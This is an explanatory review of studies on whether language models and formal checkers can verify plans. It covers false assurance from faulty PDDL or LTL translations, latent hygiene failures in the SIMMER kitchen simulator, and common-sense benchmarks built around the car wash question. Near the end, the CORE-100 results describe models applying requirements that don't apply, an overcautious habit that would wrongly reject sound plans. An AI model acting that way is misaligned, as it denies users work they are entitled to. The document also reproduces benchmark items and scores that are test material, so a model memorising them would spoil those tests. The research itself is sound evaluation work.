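Formal tools can help much more when the task is to write a plan. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe problems in PDDL and a conventional planner solve them. This combination solved every problem in three of the four puzzles and more than 90% in the fourth, while GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own. Gemini 3 Flash, which was already near 97% without help, gained almost nothing. Checking leaves less room for such gains because it requires no search for a plan, and GPT-5 already made few errors for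 the model checker to remove.

### What a formal verdict covers

Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still valuable because direct judgements come with no guarantee. If NuSMV completes its search of the two-block model and finds no counterexample, then, barring a bug in NuSMV, it has proved that F(red_on_blue) is true of every run of that model. But a language model wrote the formal model, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the formal model matches the task description, or that the description matches the actual blocks.

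Even a small mistake in the translation can change the verdict. If the translator omits the fact that the hand starts empty, NuSMV also considers runs in which it starts full. In those runs the hand can't pick up the red block, so NuSMV rejects a good plan. If the translator instead omits the rule that the blue block must be clear before something goes on top of it, NuSMV will accept a plan that stacks the red block on the blue one when a green block is already there.

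Omissions of the first kind might explain why GPT-5's errors with the checker were mostly false rejections, but Ramani and colleagues haven't yet sorted the errors by cause. They report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. A correct verdict is weak evidence that the formal model is correct, because with only two possible verdicts, a faulty model will often give the right one by luck.

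The goal formula can be wrong for the task even when every fact and rule is right. F(goal) accepts a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it, like the plan that brews tea and then pours it down the sink. The stage variable can also cause the checker to accept a bad plan if it advances even when an action is impossible. For example, a plan might begin with "unstack red from blue", which is impossible because red is on the table, and continue with the two correct steps. The first action then has no effect, the other two reach the goal, and the checker accepts a plan that VAL would reject.

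Both problems are simple to fix. The stage should advance only when the current action's preconditions hold, and the formula should be F(stage = s2 ∧ red_on_blue), which requires the goal to be true once the plan has ended. With both changes, the formula is true exactly when the plan is valid. The paper doesn't specify what happens to the stage after an impossible action, so GPT-5 may have handled this case differently across translations.

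### How often translations get the task wrong

Dantas and colleagues use the term "false assurance" for cases where a checker finds no errors in a formal model that is itself wrong, and they consider specification the main bottleneck in making agents safe. Their evidence includes the finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct, that is, described the intended task.

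*Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues released in July 2024, reports that GPT-4o got 24.8% of its problem descriptions right without examples or extra training. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, got 34.2% right after training on the benchmark's own data. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% could be solved by some plan, but they often described a different problem from the one given.

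Correctness is hard to measure because one task can have many correct descriptions. Zuo and colleagues first add everything that the stated goal implies. They then represent the objects and facts of both descriptions as graphs and test whether renaming the objects one-to-one can make the graphs identical. If the request is for any tower of three blocks, the test accepts any choice of blocks.

Two details limit what the percentages show about plan checking. The language models received the rules of each puzzle and had to write only the objects, the starting state and the goal. Dantas and colleagues therefore go beyond what the benchmark measured when they use the result to warn about wrong preconditions and effects. Many of the errors also concerned conventions. The models kept adding object types that the supplied rules didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored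 these additions. A file with this error is wrong, but it doesn't necessarily put the blocks in the wrong places.

The figures are also out of date for leading models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems in each setting. After up to two rounds of repair, GPT-5.5's descriptions matched the intended task in 93% of cases without an example in the prompt and 98% with one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% in both cases, while the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini reached only 27% and 42%. The new test problems averaged about 18 facts, while most in the original collection have more than 40, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

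The GPT-4.1-mini results show how false assurance arises. A description was accepted if it was well formed, followed the puzzle's rules, and let a planner find a plan that VAL confirmed. A language model also had to classify it as matching the request. Without an example in the prompt, 30 of 60 descriptions were accepted, but only 16 of the 60 described the right task, so at least 14 accepted descriptions were wrong. VAL's results were still correct, because each plan was valid for the problem as GPT-4.1-mini had written it.

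The language model was supposed to catch this kind of mismatch, but Rosa and colleagues agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts they compared with their own reading. The model accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful descriptions and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini for this check, and a stronger model would probably do better.

The evidence is harder to interpret for problems with durations and quantities. Nearly all the descriptions by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed the checks, but only 7% to 25% exactly matched the reference, ignoring object names. A description can differ from the reference and still be right, and the researchers had no test for equivalence in meaning on these problems, so the share of wrong descriptions is unknown.

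### A test with every rule written down

Each PlanBench question begins with the complete rules of the puzzle. GPT-5's score of 99.59% shows that it can apply such rules almost without error, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 would notice a requirement missing from the rules.

Valmeekam and colleagues designed PlanBench to limit the influence of common sense. They were dissatisfied with studies of planning that used everyday tasks, because a language model might do well on those by recalling what it had read instead of reasoning about actions. They also supplied disguised versions of the puzzles to reduce the influence of common sense further. This makes PlanBench a good test of validity, but common-sense verification depends on the knowledge that the researchers tried to exclude.

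The study also can't show which of the two methods is better at detecting an upside-down cup. A language model that judges the tea plan directly might notice the problem if someone mentions the cup's orientation. If it instead translates only the written facts and rules for a model checker, the checker will accept the plan, as VAL did. The translator could add "cup upright" as a precondition, but then the common sense would come from the language model, not the formal check. On PlanBench, adding unwritten preconditions could lower the score, because the correct answers depend only on the written rules.

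*PDDLCoder* (2026) comes closer to testing this ability. Its benchmark gives a system a general description of the task, the names of the actions, the objects, the starting state and the goal. The language model has to infer the actions' preconditions and effects itself, and the plan then runs in a simulated environment. The benchmark still tests only the unstated rules that somebody programmed into the simulator.

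### Rules that people write and review

PlanBench's own checking system avoids most of the translation problem. People wrote the formal rules of each puzzle once, and the system checks every plan for that puzzle against them. Each action in a plan is on its own line, so a simple program can match it to a formal action and pass the result to a validator. Ramani and colleagues instead had the language model write a new formal model for every plan, even though the rules of a puzzle stay the same. A mistake in hand-written rules affects every plan but only needs to be corrected once, whereas generated rules may contain a different mistake each time.

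Writing rules by hand is practical for a puzzle with four actions but less so for someone who wants to organise a dinner party. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, tried a compromise in which a language model writes the rules and the user reviews them:

1. GPT-4 picks out the rules in the user's request and fits each one to a hand-written template, for example for events that must happen in a certain order.
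2. It turns them into LTL and then into the input language of the model checker PRISM.
3. It translates the rules back into plain English. The user ticks those that are right and can ask for new versions of the others. Only ticked rules count.
4. The checker compares GPT-4's plan with these rules, and GPT-4 can revise the plan twice.

Users review only part of the translation. They see GPT-4's paraphrase of the formula, not the formula itself. GPT-4 also translates the plan into PRISM's language, and nobody reviews that step. A user could therefore approve every rule and still get a verdict on a plan that differs from the one on the screen.

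Even the hand-written templates need careful reading. One expresses "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" as G((Wednesday ∧ 6PM) → F dinnerParty), on the most sensible reading of its brackets. This requires a party at or after that time, so a party on Friday would pass. Another, meant to prevent anyone from cooking meatballs before mixing the ingredients, has the form G(¬brown U mix). This requires at every moment that mixing is happening or still to come, so a cook who mixes the ingredients once and then browns the meatballs would break the rule, unless "mix" stays true after the mixing is done. In both cases the English paraphrase could sound right, and a user who approved it would have no reason to suspect the formula.

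VeriPlan also has a slider for how strictly to enforce each rule. Rules with lower settings are less likely to be included in a given check. One participant, who was planning how to escort patients through a hospital, set the slider to 70% for the rule that nobody may travel alone, as a kind of negotiation. The checker might then have skipped that safety rule altogether.

Lee and colleagues had 12 people try the system with and without its parts. The participants rated the quality of the plans significantly higher with the full system than without the rule review or with GPT-4 alone. These ratings are subjective, and the study didn't measure how many flawed plans the checker accepted. Without the rule review, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't correct them. One said they would have to double-check every solution anyway.

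Participants described their requests as jumbled and sometimes missing important details. Five said that reviewing them as a list of rules also helped them organise their thoughts and check that nothing was missing. The model checker can't detect that a requirement was left unstated, but a person reading a short list of rules may notice.

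## Cooking plans that run to the end and still fail

A robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables. The robot can carry out each step in order, so a validator like VAL would accept the plan, but anyone who eats the salad may get ill. This is a *latent failure*, a mistake that doesn't stop a plan from running but spoils the result or makes it unsafe. It is also *irreversible*, because washing the board afterwards won't clean the vegetables.

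*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark that runs model-written cooking plans in a simulated kitchen. Unlike PlanBench, SIMMER leaves some requirements unstated. The model receives each action's preconditions and effects, but the standard prompt doesn't mention hygiene or turning off the stove.

### How the simulated kitchen detects a latent failure

The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from recipes on the instruction sites wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 wrote most of the definitions, and the researchers corrected them. Each object has fixed properties, states that can change, and a location. For example, a chicken breast is a protein that can be grabbed and cut, and it starts out raw and whole in the fridge.

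A program called the executor runs each plan in two phases:

1. It goes through the actions in order, checks their preconditions and updates the objects. A violated precondition is an *immediate failure*, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl, since the robot can hold only one thing. The executor also tracks contamination. Raw meat and unwashed vegetables contaminate the surfaces they touch, and those surfaces contaminate the next food.
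2. After the last action, it looks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on. These are the latent failures.

One of GPT-5.4's plans, for a dish with bacon, egg, bread and parmesan, shows how the two phases work together. The table lists its key steps.

| Step | Action | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Grab bacon | the raw bacon contaminates the robot's hands |
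| 16 | Put bacon in pan | the bacon is in the pan, the hands are still contaminated |
| 17–45 | Cook bacon, then egg | the bacon becomes safe to eat, the hands do not |
| 46 | Grab bread | the hands contaminate the bread |
| 53 | Put parmesan on | the hands contaminate the parmesan |
| End | Serve | contaminated food is on the plate and the stove is on |

The first phase finds nothing wrong, because no action requires clean hands. The second phase finds the contaminated food and the lit stove. With a different prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a plan that avoided the contamination by placing the bread and parmesan steps before the bacon was picked up at step 27. The new plan also included turning off the stove before serving.

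### Results for 100 recipes

Six language models each wrote plans for the same 100 recipes. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | No failure | Latent failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 11 | 4 |
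| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 | 1 | 0 |

On average, 7.2% of the plans had no failure of any kind. Latent failures affected 29–56% of the plans, depending on the model, and irreversible ones 20–45%. (One passage of the paper gives 52% as the upper limit for latent failures, which overlooks GPT-5.4.)

The last column counts the plans that would run to the end and still fail. Its numbers are much smaller than those for latent failures, because most of the plans with a latent failure also had an immediate one. According to the published pseudocode, the executor records a violated precondition and then continues as if the action had worked, so many of the latent failures are in plans a real robot could not have finished.

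Of the 600 plans, 81 had no immediate failure, but 38 of those had a latent one. A validator with a complete list of the kitchen's preconditions would have accepted all 81, even though nearly half were flawed.

The failure rates are probably higher than they would be for the best current models. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, and Llama and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off.

### Common causes and disputable rules

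Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures by cause. The most common cause was failing to track how contamination spreads from one object to the next. Other plans missed a requirement that recipes rarely mention, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it, or left out a step that comes after the meal is ready, such as turning off the oven. Two people sorted the failures independently and mostly agreed.

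People can disagree about hand-written common-sense rules such as the eggshell rule. The US Department of Agriculture's *Egg Safety* explains that producers wash commercial eggs and recommends wiping a dirty one with a clean, dry cloth. For eggs from one's own hens, *Eggs*, from Iowa State University's Center for Food Security and Public Health, recommends washing them with warm water before use. A robot that doesn't wash a supermarket egg is following official advice, but Lu and colleagues would count this as a failure.

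The final check also doesn't cover everything the paper defines as a latent failure. The paper's example is a cake without baking powder, which goes into the oven normally but doesn't rise. The pseudocode doesn't test for missing ingredients or take the goal as an input, so a plan can count as free of failures even if the dish turns out badly.

### Reviewing a plan with a checklist

All these figures measure how well models write plans, not how well they check them. But the researchers also tested two ways of adding a check. In *Self-Refine*, the model receives its own draft with a list of things to look for and returns a corrected plan. In *counterfactual foresight*, before writing down each action, the model considers whether the action is possible, what it will change, and whether it creates a hazard.

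| Model | No failure: first plan | after Self-Refine | with foresight | Latent failure: first plan | after Self-Refine | with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 35 | 54 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 44 | 52 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 27 | 24 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
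| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 46 | 39 | 37 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that foresight substantially outperforms Self-Refine on the strongest models. This holds for immediate failures, but GPT-5.4 and Claude had slightly fewer plans with latent failures after Self-Refine than with foresight. The comparison is also biased towards foresight, because these two models used more reasoning in the foresight runs. Extra reasoning can't explain the whole effect, though, since DeepSeek's number of failure-free plans rose from 1 to 26 with its settings unchanged.

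Self-Refine helped the other four models much less. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, it even increased the number of plans with an irreversible failure by four or five per model.

Both prompts name the hazards that the executor checks for. The Self-Refine checklist covers whether the robot washes its hands after touching raw meat, washes the vegetables, and turns off the stove. GPT-5.4 evidently had the hygiene knowledge to correct most of its plans, but it didn't apply it until the prompt mentioned hygiene.

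Another experiment with GPT-5.4 separated the two parts of the foresight prompt:

| Prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Keep track of the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Look for safety hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Keeping track of the state made the plans easier to carry out but no safer. Latent failures became less common only when the prompt also told the model which hazards to consider. This brings back the qualification problem, because somebody has to think of each hazard first. The experiments don't show whether GPT-5.4 would detect a hazard that its prompt left out.

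### Feedback from the kitchen

A robot could also try to discover its mistakes as it acts. In a method called ReAct, the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. With feedback from the executor, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Only 10 of the 100 plans had no failures, compared with 13 without feedback. A similar method, Inner Monologue, had much the same effect.

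The executor gives the model feedback when an action is impossible, but not when the robot's hands are contaminated. Lu and colleagues suggest that latent failures rose because the model added actions when it replanned, each of which could create a new hazard. This feedback can't replace checking the plan in advance, especially for irreversible failures, which the robot would discover too late.

### Whether poor planners are poor checkers

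A model that writes unsafe plans may still reject them when asked to check them. The planner must keep track of dozens of actions, a fixed format and a robot with one free hand, while a checker with a good checklist can concentrate on a few hazards. In SIMMER, GPT-5.4 corrected many of its own mistakes through Self-Refine. Llama and Qwen left most of theirs in place even with the checklist, so it is more reasonable to expect those models to approve their own unsafe plans. A checker that receives only a general question, such as whether the plan is sound, may miss a hazard for the same reason the planner did.

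*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu et al., 2026) compares planning and error-finding more directly, using 6,885 procedures from wikiHow. In one test, the researchers replaced a step with a similar one from another procedure in the same category and asked the model which step was wrong. In another, the model wrote a whole procedure from the goal alone, and a small language model judged whether it would work. Across 14 model configurations, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the better planners were usually better at finding the wrong step.

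The correlation is partly due to model size, since the configurations range from very small models to leading ones, and larger models tend to do better in general. There were clear exceptions. Two versions of the small model Qwen3 4B each found the wrong step in about 50% of procedures, but one wrote workable procedures 57% of the time and the other only 11%. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best planner, but Gemini 3 Flash was the best at finding wrong steps, succeeding in 71.1% of procedures compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring how well a model checks plans is therefore useful even when its planning score is known.

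Even 71.1% overstates how useful such a check would be, because the model was told that exactly one step was wrong. The test therefore doesn't measure how often it would accept a flawed procedure or reject a sound one. Gemini's accuracy rose from 68.5% on procedures with four steps to 80.3% on those with nine or more, perhaps because having more correct steps made the wrong one stand out.

### Whether one step must come before another

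Checking the order of a plan requires knowing which steps depend on which. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 2,840 questions about whether one step in a recipe must happen before, or after, another. The questions cover 57 recipes. One asks whether the dough in a shortcake recipe must go on the baking tray before the cakes cool on a rack, and the answer is yes. In half of the questions, the two steps are independent, so the answer is no.

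The models either gave only an answer or gave an answer followed by an explanation. These error rates follow from the reported recall:

| Model | Real dependencies missed | Independent steps called dependent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 14% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer only | 23% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with explanation | 7% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 24% | 54% |
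| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with explanation | 3% | 56% |

The models far too often reported a dependency between steps where none existed. A checker with this bias would catch most plans whose steps come in an impossible order, but it would also reject many good plans that differ from the usual recipe. Lal and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the order in which the steps were printed, treating an earlier step as a requirement for a later one.

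The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro with explanations, had an average F1 score of 0.73. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 0.80 but also leaned towards predicting that one step depended on another. Most models often gave contradictory answers about the same two steps when the question used "after" instead of "before". Even o1-preview did so in 15% of cases.

Lal and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that 40% involved an indirect dependency. For example, shortcakes can't cool until someone has mixed the flour and sugar, but several steps lie between the two. GPT-4o's explanation was that cooling the cakes did not depend on preparing the flour mixture.

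The answer key has mistakes too. One step in the shortcake recipe is to beat cream until it begins to thicken, and another is "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form." The key treats the two as independent because it assigns the sugar to the dough. But stiff peaks form in whipped cream, not dough, so the second step almost certainly continues the first. Scoring against this key would therefore penalize a model for giving the correct order.

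### Newer models and recipes with pictures

*MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 300 Italian recipes that have a picture for every step. Given two steps, a model had to decide whether the first must come before the second, must come after it, or is independent of it. It earned credit only if it also answered correctly when the steps were swapped.

GPT-5.1 got 74% of these pairs right in its best setting, though the researchers tested it on only a fifth of the questions to save money. Without the pictures, its best score was 62%. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 69% after training on similar recipes, higher than any open model without that training. The scores aren't comparable with those from CaT-Bench, partly because MATEO's dependent pairs are all directly linked, which leaves out the indirect dependencies that were so difficult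 for GPT-4o.

GPT-5.1 scored 29% when the prompt contained only the steps and the questions, and 58% when it also explained the terms. The question about independence asks whether two steps can be "executed in parallel", but the researchers meant that either could come first. A cook working alone can chop the onions before or after the carrots, but can't chop both at once. Some of the errors made without those explanations may therefore be reasonable answers to a badly worded question.

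After being asked to review its reasoning in MATEO, GPT-5.1 kept 98.5% of its answers, and its accuracy rose only from 73% to 74%. In SIMMER, by contrast, a review removed most of GPT-5.4's latent failures. The tasks differed, but the SIMMER prompt also listed particular hazards, while the MATEO prompt gave only a general instruction to look for inconsistencies and errors. In the DeepMind block-stacking experiments, too, specific instructions made self-checking far more effective.

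### Putting a whole procedure in order

Restoring the full order of a procedure is harder than comparing two steps. When Rahmani and colleagues shuffled the steps of the wikiHow procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, recovering the original order in 63.0% of cases. Its success rate fell from 86.8% with two steps to 33.1% with nine or more.

Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, found a similar decline with smaller models and recipes of six to eight steps. GPT-4o-mini put 73% of the steps in the right position in six-step recipes and 56% in eight-step ones. Qwen3-8B had the best overall score, 71%.

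These tests count any order other than the original as wrong, even if it would work. Anika and Miah used a language model to select recipes with a strict order, but their printed example, an apple and cheese casserole, doesn't have one. In the original recipe, the cook mixes the topping and then puts the apples in the dish. Starting with the apples would work just as well, but a model that did so would have three of the six steps in the wrong position and score 50%. The recipe also lists "serves 4-6" as its last step, though it isn't an instruction.

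The results therefore show that models often fail to reproduce a particular order, especially a long one, but not how often they would accept an order that ruins the dish. To measure that, a test needs to include both orders that ruin the dish and harmless variations.

### Judging a complete procedure against a reference

Two of the 2026 studies asked language models to judge complete procedures. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defined a *critical failure* as a flaw serious enough to keep someone from reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable, and Rahmani and colleagues adopted this definition. One flawed plan in StepBench is meant to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour. The cook sifts the flour repeatedly but never replaces any of it with cornstarch, so the result is still all-purpose flour.

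Each study had three people judge 200 model-written procedures and compared GPT-5's verdicts with the majority view:

| Study | False acceptances, share of flawed procedures | False rejections, share of sound procedures |
|---|---|---|
| How2Everything | 16% | 18% |
| StepBench | 13% | 16% |

GPT-5 agreed with the majority almost as often as individual people agreed with one another, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

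However, GPT-5 had a correct procedure beside the one it was judging. StepBench instructed it to base its verdict on the goal and this reference, and to use as little outside knowledge as possible. It could find the missing cornstarch by comparing the two procedures. *RECIPE* (2026) reports that a judge's scores fall as researchers delete, swap or move more steps of a correct procedure, but that judge also had the original for comparison.

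A robot that needs its plan checked usually has no correct procedure to compare it with, because if it had one, it could follow that instead. Without one, the check relies on the model's own knowledge, such as the fact that sifting doesn't turn ordinary flour into cake flour. The error rates of 13–18% therefore describe an easier task than common-sense verification, and the same model would probably make more mistakes without a reference.

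## Everyday questions with an unstated physical requirement

Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there too. Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) that a user of the social network Mastodon put this question to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The question spread widely in February 2026. Answering it requires noticing an unstated requirement, which block puzzles don't test, but it takes no specialist knowledge or long chain of steps.

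### One question for 53 models

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service. On one run, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times:

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five reliable models were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models, including the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Some of the other early successes were luck. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the single run, but its stated reason was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving. In the ten later runs it gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time.

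When the company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, 71.5% chose "drive" and the rest got it wrong. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the correct number is 46, because seven models scored at least 80%.

Both the people and the models had to choose between two answers, whereas in an ordinary conversation a model could ask a question back or explain when each answer applies. Opper published the data from every run, but it also has a commercial interest in the result, since its article recommends Opper's tools as a remedy.

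In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) repeated a version of the question without the forced choice, using ordinary chat products in May 2026. Of 51 new runs, 21 failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with reasoning switched off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Three Claude models passed when the amount of reasoning was left up to the model. Each setting got only one run, so chance may have affected the results here too. The question was also famous by then, and a model that saw it in training may answer it correctly without being any better at similar questions.

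### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories. One category has questions like the car wash question, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Other categories cover false premises, exponential growth, and devices that are needed to fix themselves, as when someone searches the web for how to fix a dead internet connection. A language model judged the answers.

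| Model | Right answers | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The eight models averaged only 40% in the category where an object has to be present. The two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got none of these questions right, and the other six averaged 53%.

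The last column matters more for a plan checker, which usually gets one chance to stop a bad plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning gave almost the same share of right answers, but Haiku was less consistent.

The real consistency is probably lower than the table suggests. Tang reports ten runs per question but 300 responses per model, which works out to three runs for each of the 100 questions. The changes by category come in steps of one fifteenth, which also fits five questions with three runs each. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting all three runs right, but only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

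Extended reasoning gave GPT-5.4 ten more right answers out of 300 and Claude Opus 4.6 nine more. The effect varied by category. The table converts the reported changes into numbers of answers, out of 15 per category:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What someone means in a social situation | +4 | +5 |
| Answer already stated in the question | +3 | +3 |
| Test under conditions that make it worthless | +3 | 0 |
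| Object that has to be present | +2 | −1 |
| Scope of a key word | +2 | −3 |
| Everyday misconceptions about physics | −4 | 0 |
| Negations and exceptions | −2 | 0 |

Tang explains the losses as overthinking, in which a model reasons its way from a correct first idea to a wrong answer. That may be true, but if a single question goes from right to wrong in all three runs, its category loses three correct answers. Only the gains on social meaning and on answers stated in the question are fairly large for both models. The results don't clearly show that longer reasoning helps on questions where an object has to be present.

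The study also had no formal group of human participants. Tang designed the questions so that an average adult would answer them within seconds, but Rapidata's result for the car wash question is a reason to test that assumption.

### When a usual answer wins over knowledge

Tang attributes the failures to models having learned from many examples that people usually walk to nearby destinations. The models have also learned that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but they produce the usual answer first. GPT-5.4's cooking plans fit this explanation, since most of their hygiene mistakes disappeared once the prompt mentioned hygiene.

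Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested it by changing the distance. They measured how much probability seven freely available models gave to each answer at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to a car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. The score at distance d is

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

so a positive score favours walking. For coffee, the score should start above zero and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance. The researchers instead found that the two curves had much the same shape:

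s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee + δ,

where δ is a roughly constant negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First tested distance where "drive" wins: coffee | car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
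| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

A score of +4.9 means that "walk" is about 130 times as probable as "drive". The score was lower when the goal was to wash the car, so the requirement had some influence, but at short distances the usual preference for walking was stronger. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking when the car wash was one kilometre away.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking. In Opper's test, where models also had to give their reasoning, the same model was right in one of ten runs. Changing how the question is asked can therefore reverse a model's answer.

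In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three members of the same team (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) trained a probe to tell from the internal activity of two of these models whether the unstated requirement applied to a question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. The strength of the internal signal was only weakly related to the answer the model favoured.

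They then copied the model's internal activity from a version of the question that states the requirement into the model while it processed the original question. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the information was present but didn't control the decision, at least at the point where they intervened.

The scenarios came from HOB, an earlier question set by the same team, in which the versions with and without the requirement differ in length by about ten words on average. If the study used those versions, the probe could have relied partly on the wording rather than on the requirement itself. The distance experiment avoids this problem because it does not use a probe.

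### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

A model's response can also mention a problem that its final answer doesn't take into account. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's response mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but its answer was still "walk".

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising the problem and declining to go along in 54.8% of cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Both came out in April 2026 and are among the newest models in this line of research, so current ones may do better. The researchers also kept questions because a strong model had failed them, so the scores don't show how often such failures happen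 in everyday use.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem but helped anyway in 13.5% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 21.7%. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four other models and asked again without the original task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, so the researchers conclude that models have the knowledge but suppress it.

This supports their conclusion only for the cases they retested, in which the model had already detected and mentioned the problem. The retest left out the harder cases, where a model goes straight to the calculation.

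### Requirements that don't apply

A model that always answers "drive" would pass the car wash test, but it would also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. A plan checker with the same bias would wrongly reject a plan to walk there, and a test made up only of questions about washing a car can't detect that error.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, someone has to move either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version. Ten models then answered each question seven times:

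| | Missed a requirement that applied | Followed a requirement that didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |

All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect record when the requirement applied, but it was too cautious in almost a fifth of the other cases. (The raters' figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.)

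When a question required an object to be present, the models missed the requirement 27% of the time, compared with at most 8% for any other kind of requirement, such as the shop having to offer the service. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

The team also tested whether better prompts help. They asked four models to reason step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved at telling the two versions apart, and only by four points. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was missing. This increased by 31 points how often DeepSeek R1 followed requirements that didn't apply. A checker told to look for hidden problems may likewise invent them, as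 some judges of software agents did.

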